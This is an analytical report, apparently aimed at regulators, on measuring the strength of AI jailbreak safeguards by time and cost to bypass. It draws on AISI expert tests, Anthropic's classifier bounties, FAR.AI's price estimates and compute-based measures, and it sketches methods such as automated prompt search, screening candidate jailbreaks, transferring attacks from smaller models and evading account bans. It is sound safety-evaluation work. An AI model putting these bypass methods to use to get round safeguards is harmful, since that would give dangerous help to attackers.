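The time to the first bypass also depends on what testers start with. Those who have a collection of old attacks, a program that sends prompts automatically or a description of the filters will usually finish sooner than those who start with nothing. The measured time may or may not include the time they spent building the program. The number of answers required matters just as much, because a tester who needs answers to ten questions takes longer than one who needs a single answer, and the hardest of the ten largely determines the total time.

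"31 hours" alone could describe a strong safeguard or a weak one. A more usable result might read: "Two professional red-teamers, with their own software and live feedback from the filters, worked a total of 31 hours before one technique got detailed answers to eight of ten listed requests."

### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, on the second.

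In the 10-minute case, the expert found and applied an attack that was already public, while the second model required a new one. The factor of 40 therefore compares the time to find and apply an existing attack with the time to invent one. The 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing the public attack, but they are still a fair measure of the model's exposure, since any attacker could have looked up the same attack. Davies, whose team did the work, calls time a "pretty rough metric". His talk gives two more comparisons in round numbers.

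| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

The second row should concern anyone who uses a biology test to judge a model's safeguards against all kinds of misuse. Developers have put most of their effort into biology, and a model that takes five hours to jailbreak there may take only ten minutes in another area.

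AISI also looked at whether more capable models resist attack better. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with the average success rate of attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so GPQA scores account for less than a tenth of the variation in success rates. The comparison used success rates rather than the time to the first bypass, and GPQA is an imperfect measure of ability, but the result is still a reason to reject the argument that a new model must be safer because it is more capable. Davies attributes the longer times to targeted engineering, such as separate filters.

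The figures for 2026 are in the same range. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The Decoder also gives six hours for the universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, so the two reports probably describe the same test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version, so the six hours may not apply to the released model. For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI said only that AISI's jailbreaks often took hours to develop.

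The time to the first bypass was seven hours in the 2025 test and six in the 2026 test, but the first test concerned biology and the second computer security, so the drop does not mean that safeguards got worse.

Some of AISI's figures in hours do not measure the time to a jailbreak. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December 2026 test in which GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into a simulated company network. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, so the 15.4 hours measure only its ability to attack a network.

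### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's filters

AISI's times come from a few experts. Anthropic has instead offered money to hundreds of people and counted their combined hours.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first of these programmes in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by input and output filters, and 183 actively took part over two months. Participants had to find one jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The top reward was $15,000. None of the 113 reports met these requirements.

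To estimate how many hours testers spent, Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into short intervals and counted every interval in which a tester sent a query. They chose the interval length so that the total for 69 surveyed testers matched the hours those testers reported. They estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's summary gives the more cautious figure of "over 3,000". The researchers note that testers may have overstated their hours.

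The prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so its resistance was measured on a service too restrictive to sell. One report also appeared to succeed at first, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let some text through after the output filter had flagged it. They did not count it because the filter had worked. That is reasonable in a study of filters, but a regulator judging the whole service should count it, since the attacker still receives the text.

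Willison (2025), a software developer, also criticized the bar, objecting on his weblog that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would already reveal worrying gaps. Nine reports got at least half the detail on more than six questions, or about one report for every 520 hours of work. But a lower bar would also count weaker successes. Sharma and colleagues found that many high-scoring answers contained the right keywords without usable instructions. No report answered more than five questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives.

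In February 2025 Anthropic ran a seven-day public jailbreaking challenge with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of combined effort. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It helped the attackers that Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week and that an automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough. A real attacker would have to find that out in a laboratory.

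#### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on four later versions of the filters, which paid outsiders again tested with eight questions. The paper calls an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Reported discovery time |
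|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 27 hours on average, for the four attacks that answered all eight questions |
| Filter that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 100 hours, for the one attack that answered all eight |
| Cheap filter followed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 33 hours on average, for all five |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 30 hours |

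Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version of the filter and found no jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions. The filter also refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so a developer could use it, unlike the 2025 prototype.

The times in the last column are hard to compare because two cover only attacks that got every question answered, while the other two cover all high-risk vulnerabilities. Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, prefer the rate per query because discovery times depend strongly on how much testing each system received. With more testers, the fastest one will tend to find a bypass sooner.

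The rates are also uncertain. Testers of the final version found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, whereas the previous generation's rate would have produced between three and four. If the two systems were equally weak and queries succeeded independently, a split at least this favourable to the final version would still occur about 15% of the time.

### Tests that stop before a bypass

Most people in these programmes never found a bypass. If a tester stops after 20 hours without finding one, the result is right-censored, meaning we know the tester needed more than 20 hours but not how much more. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive.

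Suppose six equally skilled people test a safeguard separately. Three find a bypass, after 8, 20 and 35 hours. The other three stop after 10, 40 and 40 hours without finding one. The average for the three successes is 21 hours, which is too low because it excludes the two people who tested for 40 hours without finding a bypass. Treating the other three as if they had succeeded when they stopped raises the average to 25.5 hours, which is still too low.

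A survival curve uses both kinds of result. It plots S(t), the estimated chance that a tester still has no bypass after t hours. The standard estimate, named after Kaplan and Meier, starts at 100% and changes only when somebody succeeds:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every success time up to t,

where n is the number of people still trying just before that time and d is the number who succeed at it.

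| Hour | Still trying | Succeed | Estimated share without a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 83% × 3/4 = 63% |
| 35 | 3 | 1 | 63% × 2/3 = 42% |

The person who stopped at hour 10 counts among the six at hour 8 and then drops out of the calculation. The curve passes 50% at hour 35, so the median time to a bypass is 35 hours. The curve ends at hour 40 because nobody worked longer than that.

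The method assumes that testers stop for reasons unrelated to their chances of finding a bypass, which is doubtful in a bounty. If testers who are making no progress tend to leave, those who remain are better than average, and the curve makes the safeguard look weaker than it is against a typical tester. If the best testers leave for better-paid work, the curve makes the safeguard look stronger than it is.

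For Anthropic's 2025 bounty, the survival curve would be a flat line at 100%, ending when the most persistent tester gave up. Any estimate for longer attacks requires an assumption about how the risk of a bypass changes over time.

### The constant-hazard model

The simplest assumption is that the risk never changes. Let λ, the hazard, be the chance per hour that a tester who has no bypass yet will find one. Over many short intervals the chances of failing multiply, and the result is

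S(t) = e^(−λt), with a mean time to bypass of 1/λ.

The best estimate of the mean is then the total hours worked by everyone, including those who failed, divided by the number of bypasses. In the example, the six people worked a total of 153 hours and found three bypasses, so the estimate is 51 hours.

If testers find no bypasses, the mean time can't be estimated by dividing hours by bypasses, but the rule of three still gives a bound, with hours in place of attacks. If they work T hours in total, λ is at most about 3/T, so the mean is at least about T/3. After 3,000 hours without a bypass, the regulator can be 95% confident that the mean is at least about 1,000 hours.

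An attacker can succeed well before the mean time to first bypass, so a mean of a thousand hours, or half a year of full-time work, is less safe than it sounds. The chance that at least one of N attackers succeeds within t hours each is 1 − e^(−Nλt), where λ is the rate of success per attacker-hour.

| Attackers working 40 hours each | If the mean is 1,000 hours | If the mean is 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
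| 1 | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 33% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 98% | 33% |

The 98% is the worst case that a test of 3,000 hours fails to rule out, not a forecast, and the true mean time to a bypass may be far longer. The figure is high because a hundred attackers who each work 40 hours put in 4,000 hours, which is more than the whole test, so a test with no bypasses provides little evidence about whether they would succeed.

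#### What the model does to the published figures

For the 1,736 hours of testing on Anthropic's final version, the same rule gives a mean of at least 580 hours to find an attack that answers all eight questions. This is lower than the 1,000 hours from 2025 only because testers worked less, so regulators should not rank safeguards by such bounds.

For high-risk vulnerabilities on the same system, the estimate is 1,736 hours, since testers found one. The reported discovery time of 30 hours covers only the successful tester's work and excludes the hours other people spent failing. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who took 30 hours as the typical time would underestimate the safeguard's strength by a factor of almost 60.

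A single success gives a very imprecise estimate of the mean time to a bypass. Participants in the public challenge found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, so the estimated mean is 3,700 hours, but the 95% interval is about 660 to 146,000 hours. If the true mean were 3,700 hours, a test as long as the earlier bounty would still find no universal jailbreak 28% of the time. The lack of one in the bounty is therefore quite compatible with the success in the challenge, even before allowing for the different questions and feedback.

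The bounds also depend on what is counted. If the bypass through the programming error counts, the bounty had one success, and the lower bound after 3,000 hours drops from 1,000 hours to about 630.

Each of AISI's comparisons uses only one time per safeguard. If two safeguards are equally hard to bypass and the hazard is constant, the chance that the second takes at least r times as long as the first is 1/(1 + r). For a ratio of 40 this is 2.4%, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true ratio could be anything from about 1 to about 1,600. For the tenfold difference between developers, the chance is 9%. A practised team's times probably vary less than they would under a constant hazard, which would make the comparisons more reliable than these calculations imply. Repeated tests by separate teams would show how much the times vary.

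### Hazards that change

Attackers learn as they work, so the hazard may rise over time. The public challenge provides some evidence of this, since all four successes came in the last two days of the week. That would happen less than 1% of the time if the hazard were constant and participants spread their hours evenly. But participants had to pass the levels in order, which may have delayed the successes, and they may have worked harder after Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day.

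The effect on a clean result can be large. Suppose the 183 active testers in the 2025 bounty had shared 3,000 hours equally, about 16.4 hours each. Under the model above, this is equivalent to one person working 3,000 hours. Suppose instead that the hazard grows in proportion to the time a person has spent, so that S(t) = e^(−(t/η)²) for some constant η. The chance that all 183 fail is e^(−183 × (16.4/η)²), and setting this to 5% gives η = 128 hours. The table compares the worst cases consistent with the same clean result.

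| One attacker's hours | Constant hazard | Hazard that grows with time spent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.6% |
| 40 | 3.9% | 9% |
| 400 | 33% | Over 99.9% |

The assumption hardly matters for an attacker who works about as long as the testers did. It greatly affects the estimate for one who works ten weeks, and a test in which everybody failed provides no evidence about which column is right. Some people do keep trying for a long time, since the universal attack on Anthropic's second system took its finder 100 hours. Developers should publish how the hours were distributed among testers, because ten testers with 300 hours each give much better evidence about a patient attacker than 183 testers with 16 hours each.

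Hazards can also fall as an attack goes on. If a safeguard has a few obvious gaps and is otherwise sound, testers find those gaps early or not at all, so the constant-hazard model overstates the danger from long attacks.

### Who the testers are

Pooling hours across attackers obscures differences in skill. Suppose 1% of capable attackers could break a safeguard within a week and the rest never could. A random group of 183 would include none of that 1% about 16% of the time, and the bounty would then produce no bypass.

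In the bounty on Anthropic's third system, a low-compute filter followed by a stronger one, no participant found a jailbreak that got full answers to all the questions. Cunningham and colleagues note that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty hours are therefore good evidence of how well a system resists a broad crowd, but a few dozen hours from a team like AISI's can be better evidence of how well it resists the best attackers than thousands of hours from a bounty.

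AISI's times have the opposite weakness, because one team produced them. Another team might have tried the successful idea first, or never. AISI also expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts, though it doesn't estimate how much longer. But once an expert has published a bypass, a novice can reuse it. The 10-minute case shows how quickly a second person can then bypass the safeguards.

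#### Learning between tests

A team that tests one model after another uses what it learned from earlier models. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks. If safeguards become twice as hard to break while the team becomes twice as fast, the measured time stays the same. Steady times of six or seven hours could therefore hide progress by developers, although they would still measure the danger from attackers who learn as fast as the team does.

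A tester might rerun an old model to check a fixed attack set, but this works badly for measuring the time to the first bypass because the team remembers how it bypassed the model before. A new team of similar skill could attack the old and new models in random order, though few people can do this work.

Anthropic also changed other parts of its programmes between tests. For the last two systems, it replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old questions and their marking schemes, which improved the submissions. Any difference from the earlier systems therefore combines the effects of better filters and better-prepared testers.

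#### Automation

An expert hour used to mean an hour of typing prompts by hand, but experts can now automate their attacks. The New York Times describes four AISI experts who, after a chatbot refused to help with a biological weapon, used their own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which generates universal jailbreaks automatically.

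Automation made little difference to the estimated hours in the 2025 bounty. When Sharma and colleagues excluded queries sent too fast for a person, their estimate changed by less than 150 hours. A test today could involve two hours of human work and a week of computing. Reporting it as "two hours" would be accurate but nearly useless, because that leaves out the computing time.

Development time makes comparisons between models even less reliable. Suppose a team spends 200 hours building a program that breaks each new model in one hour. The first model's time is 201 hours and the second's is one hour, although the second may have better safeguards. Testers should separately report the hours spent building tools, the hours spent on the model under test, the number of queries and the computing time. A regulator can then ask which of these the attacker in the threat model would have to supply.

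#### Payment

Testers work on what they are paid for. In the 2025 bounty, rewards rose with the number of questions answered, and an answer qualified if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour, which is low for an experienced security researcher. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that testers with stronger incentives might have found more powerful attacks.

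For its last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, paid extra for more detailed answers and paid less for attacks that worked on only a few questions. These changes direct effort towards the most dangerous jailbreaks, but they also give people less reason to report partial progress towards a universal jailbreak. A drop in reported partial bypasses after such a change may therefore result from the new rewards rather than better filters.

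## Measuring the cost of a bypass

The cost to bypass is the expected money that a stated attacker spends to find a jailbreak that meets a stated bar. Hours of human work are a poor measure of how hard an automated attack is, because a program can send thousands of prompts overnight, but someone still has to pay for those prompts. Security engineers have long rated other systems similarly, by the computing effort needed to break them, which they call the work factor.

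A regulator can compare the price of a bypass with the attacker's budget in the threat model. The novice attacker described by Clymer and colleagues has less than $30,000, so a safeguard that costs $300 to bypass is too weak to stop that attacker. But the same test can produce very different prices, depending on what the tester counts.

### How FAR.AI calculates a price

Timm and colleagues put a price on the jailbreaks in their leaderboard. They imagine an attacker who has FAR.AI's software and tries its ready-made combinations of techniques in random order. The attacker stops at the first one that works reliably throughout a domain. In outline,

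cost = price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate.

The price per attempt comes from the length of the prompts and answers and from the fee the developer charges for them.

The number of attempts per candidate depends on how the attacker tests candidates. A careful attacker first screens each candidate on 8 requests and drops it unless at least 4 succeed. Candidates that pass get a full check on 103 requests, including the first 8. If a share s of candidates passes, the average number of attempts per candidate is 8 + 95 × s. With 5% passing, that is about 13, compared with 103 without the screen.

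The figure of 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. The attacker wants to distinguish a jailbreak that works on 85% of requests from one that works on only 75%, the bar for a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues allow a 5% chance of accepting the weaker one and a 20% chance of missing the stronger one. These risks correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard errors, so the number of requests needed is

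n = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6,

which rounds up to 103. The 0.10 is the gap between the two rates. Halving it to 0.05 raises the number of requests to 441.

Timm and colleagues then use a looser pass mark than this calculation implies. A candidate passes with 78 successes out of 103, and one with a true success rate of 75% would reach that almost half the time. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a pass mark of about 85. They partly compensate by first marking down most candidates with success rates below 90%, but a candidate with a true rate of 75% would still pass more than a third of the time.

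The number of candidates an attacker tries depends on how common working jailbreaks are. If 20 out of 1,000 work, the attacker will try about 50 before finding one. Timm and colleagues raise this number when the working jailbreaks share techniques, using the overlap measure described earlier. If the overlap halves the effective number of successes, the number of tries doubles to about 100.

This correction is debatable, because an attacker who draws at random from the same pool will find one of the 20 after about 50 tries, however similar those 20 are. The correction makes more sense for an attacker who builds a different pool, where that one idea may be less common.

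The table works through an invented example with these numbers and a price of 10 cents per attempt.

| | With the screen | Without the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Price per attempt | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Candidates tried, after doubling for overlap | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per candidate | 12.75 | 103 |
| Expected cost | $128 | $1,030 |

### Two prices for the same safeguard

FAR.AI's headline figures are $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The first two are averages that Timm and colleagues calculated without the formula above, by dividing what they spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks that random search found.

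Real attackers usually need only one jailbreak, and the formula estimates its cost. The next table gives the results for Grok and Gemini.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
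| Computer security | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biology | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The choice of definition matters most for Grok in computer security. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives the average spend there as $24 and calls it Grok's weakest domain. The formula puts the cost of finding one jailbreak there at $206, the highest of the four domains in which Grok failed. More thorough checking can explain at most about a threefold difference. The rest must come from the two adjustments, for overlap and for jailbreaks that barely qualify. A regulator deciding which of Grok's domains to fix first would reach opposite conclusions from the two figures.

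In the technical report, the $58 is the average spend per jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and none of Grok 4.5's universal jailbreaks worked in biology. FAR.AI's announcement, however, describes the $58 as enough to develop an attack that extracts harmful information in every domain tested.

### What the $14,200 bound means

When no candidate works, the formula divides by zero. Timm and colleagues therefore use the rule of three and assume that three of the 1,000 random combinations might have worked, so the attacker would expect to try about 334 to find one that works. The resulting price is right-censored, meaning the true price could be higher. If the pool contains no universal jailbreak, searching it won't find one at any price.

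Like the bounds on time, this bound grows with the size of the test. With the same safeguards, the same method would have given $1,420 if FAR.AI had tried 100 combinations without success, and $142,000 if it had tried 10,000 without success. A developer can therefore raise its bound just by paying for more attempts.

The $14,200 bound is also a mean, so if each dollar spent has the same chance of success, an attacker with $1,420 still succeeds about 10% of the time. Even at face value, the bound is less than half of the $30,000 in Clymer and colleagues' threat model.

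#### Why every bound is the same

The bound is $14,200 in all five domains for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and in biology for Grok and Gemini. The four companies charge different fees and their models produce answers of different lengths, so these 12 bounds would differ if each used the model's own price per attempt. They must all use a single price, which Timm and colleagues do not specify.

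A total of $14,200 for 334 candidates, with 103 attempts each, works out to about 41 cents per attempt. Grok cost far less per attempt. Its 63 jailbreaks averaged $58 each, for a total of about $3,650 over at least 40,000 attempts, or no more than about 9 cents per attempt.

The screen should also lower the bound, but it hardly does. On Gemini in chemistry, screening cuts the expected cost from $3,300 to $307, because the attacker drops most candidates after 8 attempts. On a model where almost nothing works, the saving should be even larger. If practically every candidate fails the screen, the formula gives

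$14,200 × 8 / 103 ≈ $1,100.

Timm and colleagues nevertheless report $14,200 both with and without the screen. In their sensitivity analysis, the bound stays between $12,500 and $14,200 for every screen they try. These figures fit a calculation in which nearly every candidate passes the screen and goes on to the full check. A working jailbreak would usually pass, but the attacker here spends almost all the money on candidates that don't work.

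The $14,200 therefore applies to an attacker who never screens, and should be compared with the other figures for that attacker. On that basis, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost at least 15 to 20 times as much to bypass as Grok in the four domains where Grok failed, and at least 2 to 7 times as much as Gemini. For its headline claim of a more than hundredfold spread, FAR.AI compares an average spend with a bound from a different calculation. This test doesn't establish a spread that large, though the real one may well be.

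For an attacker who does screen, the bound of about $1,100 still exceeds every estimate for Grok and Gemini outside biology, so the order of the models stays the same. For biology on Grok, a price of 9 cents per attempt would lower the bound to about $240. A regulator should therefore not use the published figure of $14,200 as evidence that Grok's biology safeguards are expensive to bypass.

### Which conclusions survive a change of assumptions

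Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions one at a time and recalculated the median cost over the five domains for each model. Grok was always the cheapest to bypass, Gemini came next, and the other two stayed at their bounds. The dollar amounts moved a great deal:

| Setting | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No screen | $925 | $3,300 |
| Screen of 3 requests | $122 | $285 |
| Screen of 8 requests (default) | $164 | $393 |
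| Screen of 30 requests | $323 | $979 |

Short screens save the most money. With a screen of 30 requests, the attacker pays at least twice as much as with the default on Gemini and almost twice as much on Grok, though this is still only about a third of the cost without a screen. The cost also rose roughly in proportion to the size of the full check when Timm and colleagues varied it from 21 to 441 requests.

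Raising the bar for a universal jailbreak lowers the estimated cost, even though a more reliable jailbreak should be harder to find. This happens because the sample-size calculation requires 142 requests for the full check at a bar of 60% but only 25 at 90%, and this saving outweighs the effect of fewer candidates passing. Two developers who use different bars could therefore publish costs that make the weaker safeguard look stronger.

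Timm and colleagues also label each price as weak (under $500), moderate (up to $5,000) or strong. Gemini's safeguards in computer security are moderate if the attacker screens ($581) and strong if the attacker doesn't ($6,200). Because the label changes with the attacker's efficiency, it is a poor basis for an approval threshold. The ranking is much safer to use, for example to decide which of several models needs more testing.

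### Counting computation instead of dollars

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures an attacker's effort in computing operations, because some queries take much more computation than others. An attack that sends a ready-made template needs little computation beyond what the target uses to answer, whereas one that searches using the target's internal calculations may evaluate more than a hundred variants before each query. A test that allows both attacks ten queries ignores this difference.

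The operation count for each query includes the target's answer, the attacker's own software and the judge that marks the result. Passing text through a language model takes about 2 × N × L operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and L is the length of the text in tokens, or word fragments. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 3.5 trillion operations to process 250 tokens.

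They then plot the share of harmful requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average number of operations spent per request. The main measure is the amount of computation at which this share first reaches 50%. The table shows results on the 200 requests of HarmBench, with at most ten queries per request. Computation is given in trillions of operations.

| Model | Templates: computation to reach 50% | Templates: success within 10 queries | Internal search: computation to reach 50% | Internal search: success within 10 queries |
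|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 22.8 | 94% | 399.7 | 73% |
| Tulu 3, after instruction training | 52.4 | 50% | Not reached | 31% |
| Tulu 3, final version | 25.7 | 90% | 503.6 | 54% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 21.2 | 86% | Not reached | 36% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 24.5 | 83% | 189.0 | 67% |

Breaking the larger Qwen2.5 model by internal search takes 20 times as much computation as breaking the smaller one, but with templates it takes less than 3 times as much. An attacker can choose templates, which need less computation, so the larger model's real advantage is less than threefold. A developer who reported only the computation needed for internal search would greatly overstate the protection.

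Safeguards can also weaken during development. Tulu 3 was hardest to break after its instruction training, and two later stages of training reduced the effort needed to attack it. The extra safety training on Qwen3 slightly increased the effort needed for template attacks but made internal search much more successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training used ordinary sentences, while internal search produces text unlike them. Measuring the effort needed to break an earlier version, or to succeed with one type of attack, is therefore not good evidence of how well the version a developer wants to release resists jailbreaks.

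The averages also hide differences between subjects, which matter because an attacker may be interested in only one. On the Qwen3 model with extra safety training, reaching 50% took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime.

#### What the operation counts can't show

Ehghaghi and colleagues give the cost as infinite when an attack did not reach 50%. This result is also right-censored, because they know only that ten queries were not enough. Their second measure, average efficiency, helps distinguish such cases. On Tulu 3 after instruction training, neither internal search nor an attack that rewrites prompts with a language model reached 50%, but rewriting gained about seven times as much success for the same computation.

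The price also covers only one answer to one request, so an attacker with 50 questions pays it for each one. FAR.AI's price is for a reusable technique that the attacker pays for once.

The operation counts are better suited to comparisons than to conversion into money. By the published formula, a judge with 8 billion parameters needs about 32 trillion operations to read one answer of about 2,000 tokens. Yet the reported total for breaking the smallest Qwen model with templates, is only 8.2 trillion. The absolute values are doubtful until someone explains this discrepancy.

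The most demanding attack took 3 to 10 hours on a single chip to cover all 200 requests, or at most 3 minutes per request. At an assumed rent of $1 an hour, each request would cost at most 5 cents. The models are small and anyone can download them, so computation is hardly an obstacle to misusing them. The study did not cover commercial services with filters, or attacks designed around a particular defence.

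### Bounties as a price signal

Developers also put a price on jailbreaks when they offer rewards for them. In principle, an unclaimed reward suggests that finding a jailbreak costs more than the reward is worth, and a claimed one suggests that it costs less.

OpenAI has offered such rewards for biology since 2025. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) promised $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten of its questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did the same with several prompts. OpenAI was therefore willing to pay $15,000 more for a reusable jailbreak. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward at $25,000 but cut the number of questions to five. In July 2026, the *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled the top reward to $50,000.

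The higher reward doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards became twice as expensive to bypass. It applies to GPT-5.5 as well as the newer GPT-5.6, so it can't measure an improvement from one model to the next. A developer may raise a reward because jailbreaks have become harder to find, because they would do more damage, or because it wants more people to take part, and the amount alone doesn't show which.

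An unclaimed reward is weak evidence that a bypass is expensive, especially when only the first winner gets paid. Suppose 100 equally good teams compete for $25,000. Each has at most a 1% chance of winning, so a team that cares only about money should spend no more than $250. Together the teams would spend up to $25,000, but each would put in far less effort than a single attacker willing to spend that much.

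Restricting who can enter a bounty programme further weakens the evidence it provides. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that OpenAI's programme for GPT-5.5 accepted only applicants with relevant experience, required a confidentiality agreement and covered a single product. The post also objects that nobody outside OpenAI can see which reports it accepts or rejects. A regulator using a bounty as evidence should ask for the number of active participants, their hours and every rejected report with the reason for rejection.

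A reward also differs from what a criminal would pay. A researcher may accept less in exchange for recognition and a clear conscience, while a criminal may value the jailbreak for the crime it makes possible. FAR.AI likewise warns that its dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price.

### Costs that the price leaves out

#### Skilled work

FAR.AI's prices include the developer's charge for each request, but not wages. Timm and colleagues assume the attacker already has their software, and they say the figures are useful for anyone else only for comparing models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that an attacker can find some of the building blocks in about fifteen minutes of searching online. Writing a program that combines them, sends them and grades the answers takes much longer.

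The expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 far more often than the random ones, so skill can also reduce what an attacker spends on fees, but an attacker who hires such an expert pays more in wages.

Wages are probably most of the cost of bypassing the best-defended models. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for these models takes his organisation weeks. At an assumed $200 an hour, three weeks of full-time work would cost $24,000. The UK AI Security Institute reportedly needed six hours for GPT-5.5, which would cost $1,200 at the same rate, although its testers may have had help that an outside attacker lacks. Either figure is a better guide to a skilled attacker's costs than the $14,200, because it comes from people who found a jailbreak.

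#### Lost accounts

An automated search produces many refusals, and a developer that monitors accounts may ban the attacker. Trying 334 candidates with 8 requests each takes about 2,670 requests. If the developer bans an account after 50 suspicious requests, the attacker loses 53 accounts, which adds about $1,060 to the cost at $20 per replacement.

Gleave considers account bans currently weak because resellers make it easy to get a new account. He suggests requiring a deposit, such as $500, before a customer can use the latest model, which would make bans costly without identity checks. If the attacker in the example lost the full deposit with each ban, the bans would cost $26,500, far more than the requests. A regulator can ask for the cost of the requests and the cost of the bans separately, since the first depends on how well the filters work and the second on how well the developer enforces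 its bans.

Some attackers can avoid most of this risk by preparing the attack on another model. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed prompts on the smallest Qwen model and sent them to a larger one, Qwen3 8B. The prompts succeeded on 15% of requests, and more computation barely improved the rate. Although this rate is low, the attacker did the computationally intensive part of the work without risking an account.

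#### Sharing

Finding a jailbreak is a one-time cost. If an attacker spends $14,200 and passes the result to 1,000 others, that comes to $14.20 per recipient. The cost is therefore most informative about the first attacker, and even a high cost gives little protection against a group that shares what it learns.

Sharing a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to notice, because more people use it. Gleave compares jailbreaks to unknown software flaws, which attackers can exploit quietly until the owner fixes them. The fix is much cheaper and faster if the developer can retrain a separate filter instead of the main model. How long a jailbreak works therefore matters as much as its price. One that costs $14,200 and works for two days costs $7,100 a day, while one that costs the same and works for 100 days costs $142 a day. A developer that reports a cost should also report how quickly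 it has detected and fixed earlier jailbreaks.

#### Changing prices

Dollar figures become outdated as the price of computation changes, even if the safeguards stay the same. If that price halved every year, an attack that costs $14,200 today would cost $3,550 in two years. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue for counting operations partly because anyone can convert them into dollars at the current price of hardware.

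The developer of a commercial service also sets its fee. Doubling the fee doubles the measured cost of a bypass without improving the safeguards, and lowering it makes the safeguards look weaker. Developers should therefore report the number of attempts and the amount of text alongside the dollar figure, so that a regulator can recalculate the cost later.

#### Switching to another model

An attacker who wants help with a chemical weapon has no reason to spend $14,200 on Claude Fable 5 if Grok 4.5 gives equally useful help for $102. The relevant figure is therefore the lowest price among all the models that are good enough for the task. Approving another well-defended model does not change that price, but approving a badly defended one can lower it for every attacker.

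The effect of an approval therefore depends on the domain. In chemistry, a new model that costs $400 to bypass would not lower the minimum price of a bypass, because Grok is already cheaper to bypass, but it would still add danger if it were more capable than Grok. In biology, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on any of the four current models, so a $400 bypass of the new model could open a route not known to exist at that price on any of them.

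Models with published weights complicate this comparison. Gleave says that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight model and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. If such a model can already give an attacker the help they want, making a commercial model's safeguards harder to bypass does little to stop them. If it can't, those safeguards protect the abilities that open models lack. A regulator needs a measure of that difference in ability before deciding how hard the safeguards must be to bypass.

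## Judging the severity of one reported bypass

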